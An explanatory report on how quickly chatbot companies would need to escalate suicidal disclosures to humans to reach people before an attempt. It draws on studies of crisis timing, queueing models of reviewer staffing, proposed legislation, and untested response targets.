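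Means Matter's *Duration of Suicidal Crises* breaks down the results of a Houston study that Simon and colleagues published in 2001. Its 153 participants, aged 13 to 34, had survived suicide attempts that nearly killed them or easily could have. Asked how long they had taken between deciding and acting, 24% said less than five minutes, 24% said 5 to 19 minutes, 23% said 20 minutes to an hour, 16% said two to eight hours, and 13% said a day or more.

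If an alert goes out at the moment of the decision, the chain is fast enough for everyone whose time between decision and attempt is longer than the chain takes. A one-hour review would therefore end before the attempt for 29% of the Houston group (16% + 13%). The table shows the same calculation for the Austrian and Indian interviews. The researchers did not calculate these shares, and the table gives a range where the published figures don't allow an exact answer.

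| Length of the chain | Houston, from the decision | Innsbruck, from the decision | Innsbruck, from the first current thought | India, from the first current thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 76% | 26% or more | 52% or more | About 75% |
| 10 minutes | 52–76% | 26% | 52% | 50–75% |
| 20 minutes | 52% | 26% or less | 52% or less | 50–75% |
| 60 minutes | 29% | 26% or less | 52% or less | 24–50% |

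An hour is also OpenAI's upper target for reviewing a Trusted Contact alert. Joan's sister would then need another 15 minutes, which doesn't change the Houston figure because the published answers jump from one hour to two.

These shares are upper limits, because they assume that the person tells the chatbot about the decision immediately, that the software catches it, and that someone reaches the person. Suppose 100 people attempt suicide, and 27 of them tell a chatbot as soon as they decide. That number is generous, because it is based on the share of Bagge's patients who communicated about suicide to anyone in the last six hours before their attempt. At the success rates assumed earlier for software, reviewers and helpers, about one in three of the 27, or nine people, could get human help. With the Houston timings, an hour-long chain would reach about three of the nine before the attempt,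 a 20-minute chain five, and a five-minute chain seven.

Doubling the share of people who answer would therefore help about as much as cutting the chain from an hour to 20 minutes. It may also be cheaper, since a better choice of channel could achieve it without more staff.

### Why do Houston and Innsbruck disagree?

A ten-minute chain would have been fast enough for 26% of the Innsbruck patients but for at least 52% of the Houston group. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with samples this small.

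One difference is how dangerous the attempts were. *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters* included only attempts that were nearly fatal or used very dangerous means, while the Innsbruck study had no such requirement. The slower patients in Innsbruck had higher suicidal intent, so a sample of very dangerous attempts might well include more slow attempts. But severity can't be the whole explanation, because the 36 people in Houston who acted in under five minutes had injuries about as severe as those of the others who attempted suicide, even though fewer of them had expected to die.

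The questions also differed. Deisenhammer and colleagues asked about both the first thought and the decision, but the Houston interviewers asked only about the decision, so some people in Houston may have included time they spent wavering. Their answers do look more like the Innsbruck answers about the whole process. In Innsbruck, 48% of patients said the whole process took ten minutes or less, and in Houston between 24% and 48% gave a time that short. The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap, though nobody seems to have tested this by asking the same people both versions of the question.

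Memory may have added to the difference. The Innsbruck interviews took place within three days of the attempt, while the Houston ones took place more than five days after it on average, and up to 33 days after. The Houston group was also younger, but neither study found that age affected how quickly people acted.

Means Matter also cites an Australian study in which 40% of emergency patients had acted within five minutes of deciding. A five-minute chain would have been fast enough for the other 60%, a smaller share than in Houston. It seems safer to plan with the Innsbruck figures for people who may act within minutes, since responding faster than necessary mostly costs a company more in wages.

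It is unclear which figures better describe people who die by suicide. The Iwate data suggest that fatal crises tend to be longer, but Simon and colleagues think their 24% figure is too low for fatal attempts, because studies of people who died often classify most deaths as impulsive. In a study of 268 hospital patients in Sri Lanka that Means Matter describes, over half of the 13 who died had thought about the attempt for less than 30 minutes, much like the survivors.

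### How much does it help to start earlier?

Seven of the Houston patients said only a second passed between deciding and acting. If the chain starts at the decision, nobody can reach such a person in time, so it has to start earlier.

In Innsbruck, a ten-minute chain would have been fast enough for 21 of the 82 patients if it had started at the decision, and for 43 if it had started at the first current thought. Even if faster review cut a company's chain from an hour to ten minutes, a chain that started at the decision would still be fast enough for only those 21 patients.

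Often both improvements are necessary. Suppose Joan would have acted at 9:48, ten minutes after deciding. If the company removed the queue and the review and alerted her sister at 9:38, the sister's call would come at 9:53, too late. If the software instead flagged Joan's 9:30 remark but the company kept its 14 minutes of waiting and review, the call would come at 9:59, also too late. With both changes, her sister would get through at 9:45. But if Joan had mentioned her passing thoughts the day before, the original chain would have been fast enough.

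Many people do give a sign that early. About a third of the Houston patients said they had told someone they were considering suicide or had left clues before the attempt. The proportion was similar in the fastest group (14 of 36) and the rest (38 of 114). Simon and colleagues think the fastest group most likely did this before deciding to attempt suicide. Of the 150 patients, 44 had discussed suicide with somebody in the previous 30 days, but only seven of them were in the fastest group. The interviews date from 1992 to 1995, so these patients were confiding in people rather than chatbots.

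About 19% of the patients studied by Otsuka and colleagues had been having suicidal thoughts for more than a week. If one of them had told a chatbot when the thoughts began, the company could have taken two days to handle the case and still had most of the week left.

Acting on early signs would also produce more false alarms, so asking a question or offering to make a safety plan is a more suitable response to them than messaging a relative.

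### How many reviewers would this take?

If software flagged all of the roughly 1.2 million users a week implied by OpenAI's estimate, and nobody else, reviewers would receive about 7,100 cases an hour, day and night. At ten minutes per case, about 1,190 reviewers would be busy at any moment.

If software could narrow these cases down to the most urgent 1%, about 71 cases would arrive each hour, and only 12 reviewers would be busy at a time. But the true share in immediate danger is unknown. Glasner and colleagues found one acute case in 71 assessments, which is consistent with any rate between 0.04% and 7.6%. At 7.6%, 90 reviewers would be busy at a time instead of 12.

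Talking to people takes longer than reviewing their messages. If a counselor chatted with each of those 71 people for 53 minutes, the average length of a 988 text conversation, 63 counselors would be busy at a time. *Using Discrete-Event Simulation to Model Web-Based Crisis Counseling Service Operation* (Chiang, Law and Yip, 2024) reports an average of 92 minutes for high-risk chats at Open Up, a text-based crisis service for young people in Hong Kong. At that length, about 110 counselors would be busy at a time.

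### Why does a fast response need spare staff?

If 12 reviewers' worth of work arrives on average, 12 reviewers are not enough. Cases arrive at random, so sometimes 20 come in at once and sometimes none do. Busy minutes leave a backlog, and reviewers can't prevent it by working ahead in quiet minutes because the cases haven't arrived yet.

The Erlang C formula, which call centers use, shows how long people wait as a result. Let *a* be the load, meaning the number of cases per minute times the minutes each one takes, and let *N* be the number of reviewers on duty. The chance that a new case has to wait is

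*C* = *X* / (*S* + *X*),

where

*X* = (*a*^*N* / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *a*) and *S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1)!

*S* represents all the situations in which at least one reviewer is free, and *X* represents those in which everyone is busy. The average wait, including the cases that don't wait at all, is

*C* × (minutes per case) / (*N* − *a*).

A small company might have three cases an hour that take ten minutes each, so the load is 0.5. With one reviewer, *X* and *S* are both 1, so half the cases have to wait. The average wait is ten minutes, even though the reviewer is idle half the time. With two reviewers, one case in ten has to wait, and the average wait falls to 40 seconds.

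For the larger company with 71 urgent cases an hour, the formula gives these results:

| Reviewers on duty | Share of time they are busy | Cases that wait | Average wait | Cases that wait more than 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 99% | 97% | About 1 hour 40 minutes | 92% |
| 13 | 92% | 68% | 6 minutes | 39% |
| 14 | 85% | 46% | 2 minutes | 16% |
| 15 | 79% | 30% | 1 minute | 6% |
| 16 | 74% | 19% | 28 seconds | 3% |

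Adding a thirteenth reviewer cuts the average wait from well over an hour to six minutes. But to make long waits rare, the company has to pay 15 or 16 reviewers, who will have nothing to review for a fifth to a quarter of their time. *The growing pains of the 2024/2025 Portugal's NHS telephone triage system* projects the same pattern for a national health line, with waits rising sharply as the line approaches capacity.

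Large services need proportionally fewer spare staff. If all 1.2 million cases went to reviewers, having 1,225 people on duty would keep the average wait to a few seconds, and that is only 3% more people than the average load requires. So a review service shared by several small companies could be faster and cheaper than separate teams.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at a steady average rate, but crises don't. In Houston, about two-thirds of the fastest attempts took place between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. Suppose the number of urgent cases doubles to 143 an hour in the evening. Fifteen reviewers can handle 90 an hour, so after three hours about 160 cases are waiting, and the next person has to wait about an hour and three-quarters. A company therefore has to staff each part of the day separately, which requires good forecasts. *Forecasting call and chat volumes at online helplines for mental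 health* (De Boer, Mérelle and colleagues, 2023) presents models for such forecasts, developed with data from 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline.

Chiang and colleagues simulated Open Up's arrivals, shifts and meal breaks because they considered the standard formulas too unrealistic. About 37% of visitors reached a counselor when 15 counselors were spread over the day's four shifts, and 55% did when there were 24. The share leveled off at 64%, partly because a quarter of visitors never accepted the terms of service. About 46% of the people who gave up waiting did so between 7 p.m. and midnight.

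Open Up's chat system kept people in the queue after they had left, and counselors had to close those cases one by one. Closing them automatically would have raised the share of visitors who reached a counselor by about four percentage points, without adding counselors. A company's review queue could have the same problem if it keeps alerts open for users who are already talking to a crisis line.

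### What response times have people proposed?

No published standard appears to set a time limit for the whole chain, from the first sign to contact with a person. The Jed Foundation, an American nonprofit that works to prevent youth suicide, asks companies in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* for a warm handoff to services such as 988 or Crisis Text Line, but sets no time limit. According to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026), researchers don't yet know whether a warm handoff improves outcomes or what the chatbot should do if no counselor is free.

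A California bill known as the PAUSE Act would have required companies to respond to a user's first credible statement of intent or desire to harm themselves or others with an immediate warning and links to 988, according to the April 2026 version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026). After a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop talking until a human moderator had reviewed the case. None of the laws states have passed sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, so this rule would have been new.

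The rule suits crises that build slowly. OpenAI's software reportedly flagged more than 20 of Adam Raine's messages a week by April 2025. If even a few of those had counted as credible statements, the rule would have required a person to review his conversations. The rule is much weaker in a fast crisis, because it doesn't require a person to act on the first statement, and the user may not make another.

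The committee's analysis mentions no deadline for the moderator, even though the chatbot must stay silent until the review is over. In the example above, that silence would usually last 10 or 11 minutes with 15 reviewers, but could easily last two hours with 12. Meanwhile, the person would have only an automatic message and a list of phone numbers. A law that requires such a pause should also limit its length or let the chatbot keep the person company until the review ends.

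Open Up's standard is an 85% chance of reaching a counselor within ten minutes. Chiang and colleagues found that the service already met it among people who stayed in the queue. But in their simulation of existing staffing, about half of the people who accepted the terms gave up before a counselor answered. If those people are counted, the service meets the standard only at the highest staffing level. Leaving out people who give up can make a service appear to improve as its queue gets worse.

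Related fields have the same gap. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence* (2026), a review of AI tools for survivors, found that many sources called for escalation to a human, but none defined what should trigger it, how long it may take, and what happens if it fails. A standard for suicidal crises needs to define all three. It should also measure the delay from the user's message rather than from the flag, and cover the slowest cases as well as the average.

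### What would each kind of crisis require?

The following targets are derived from the figures above. They are not a clinical guideline, and nobody has tested them.

| Situation | Signs in the conversation | Who should act | How fast | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt is likely within minutes | The person has decided to act, or is preparing to | The chatbot, then a crisis counselor | Chatbot in its next reply, counselor within 5 minutes | Warm |
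| An attempt is likely within hours | The person badly wants to die, or has a plan for later | A reviewer, then a trusted contact or clinician | Review within 15 minutes, contact within an hour | Warm if possible |
| The risk lasts for days | The person has passing thoughts, or mentions an old plan | The user, with the chatbot's help, then ordinary care | Question in the next reply, check-in the next day, care within days | Cold, with a follow-up |

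**The whole chain would have to finish within minutes.** A reviewer has no time to study the case and then look for someone else to help, so the first human to see the conversation has to be the one who talks to the person. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), Ursula Whiteside suggested that a chatbot should help someone in an acute crisis through "the next 10 minutes" and offer to connect them to 988 during that time.

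In the United States, the chatbot should offer to start a call to 988 and keep writing while it rings. Texting 988 takes too long for this kind of crisis, so people who can't speak aloud need another option, such as a counselor who joins the chat. The counselor could also reach some of the people who don't answer the phone. In the first cohort, Sona's clinicians called from an unknown number and never reached 56 people. Of those, 48 used the chatbot again after the alert, though some may have come back only days later.

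If the person has named a trusted contact and agreed to immediate alerts, the company should notify the contact while the counselor is trying to reach the person. Waiting to see whether the counselor gets through would add one delay to the other.

**Within hours.** Coppersmith's surveys suggest that a rise in suicidal desire often comes two to three hours before a rise in intent. An hour-long chain would fit within that gap, but review could take only part of the hour. If detection takes 8 minutes and the contact takes 30 minutes to see the alert and call, 22 minutes remain. Limiting the wait and review to 15 minutes in total would leave seven minutes for delays. If the contact hasn't responded after about ten minutes, the reviewer should try someone else.

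**When a crisis builds over days**, speed matters less than whether the person eventually gets care. The chatbot can ask about suicidal thoughts, help the person make a safety plan, and suggest that they name a trusted contact while they are calm. Giving a phone number is an acceptable handoff if the chatbot later asks whether they called and what happened. It makes sense to ask the next day, because the low-risk periods in Coppersmith's study lasted 17 to 19 hours on average.

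Sorting people into these groups will often go wrong. Joan wrote that she would end her life "tonight", which could mean in five minutes or in three hours. When the timing is unclear, the chatbot should assume the shorter time for steps that place little burden on the person, such as asking a direct question or offering to start a call. Before any step that could harm them if the alarm is false, such as a police visit, a human should find out more.

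Giving urgent cases priority can also lead people to exaggerate their risk. Open Up once used a chatbot to ask users about their risk and decide who should go first. The chatbot rated 30% of its cases as high-risk or in crisis, while counselors rated only 1% of theirs that way. Spot checks showed that some users had exaggerated to skip the queue, and the service dropped the system. Software that assesses the whole conversation may be harder to game, but it is more reliable to keep the queue so short that nobody gains much by exaggerating.

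Some users also won't want the fastest help. In the survey *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), participants ranked six possible replies to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts and partly wants to act on them. An immediate connection to a human was the first choice of 22% and the last choice of 25%. Participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred replies that offered resources or a handoff over replies that continued the conversation. Those with at least two markers of risk had almost no preference between the two kinds of reply.

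They were answering a hypothetical question, and someone in a crisis might choose differently. But the result is a reason for the chatbot to offer the call and keep talking even if the person declines. A person who declines a counselor at 9:39 may accept one at 9:45 if the conversation is still going and the chatbot offers again.
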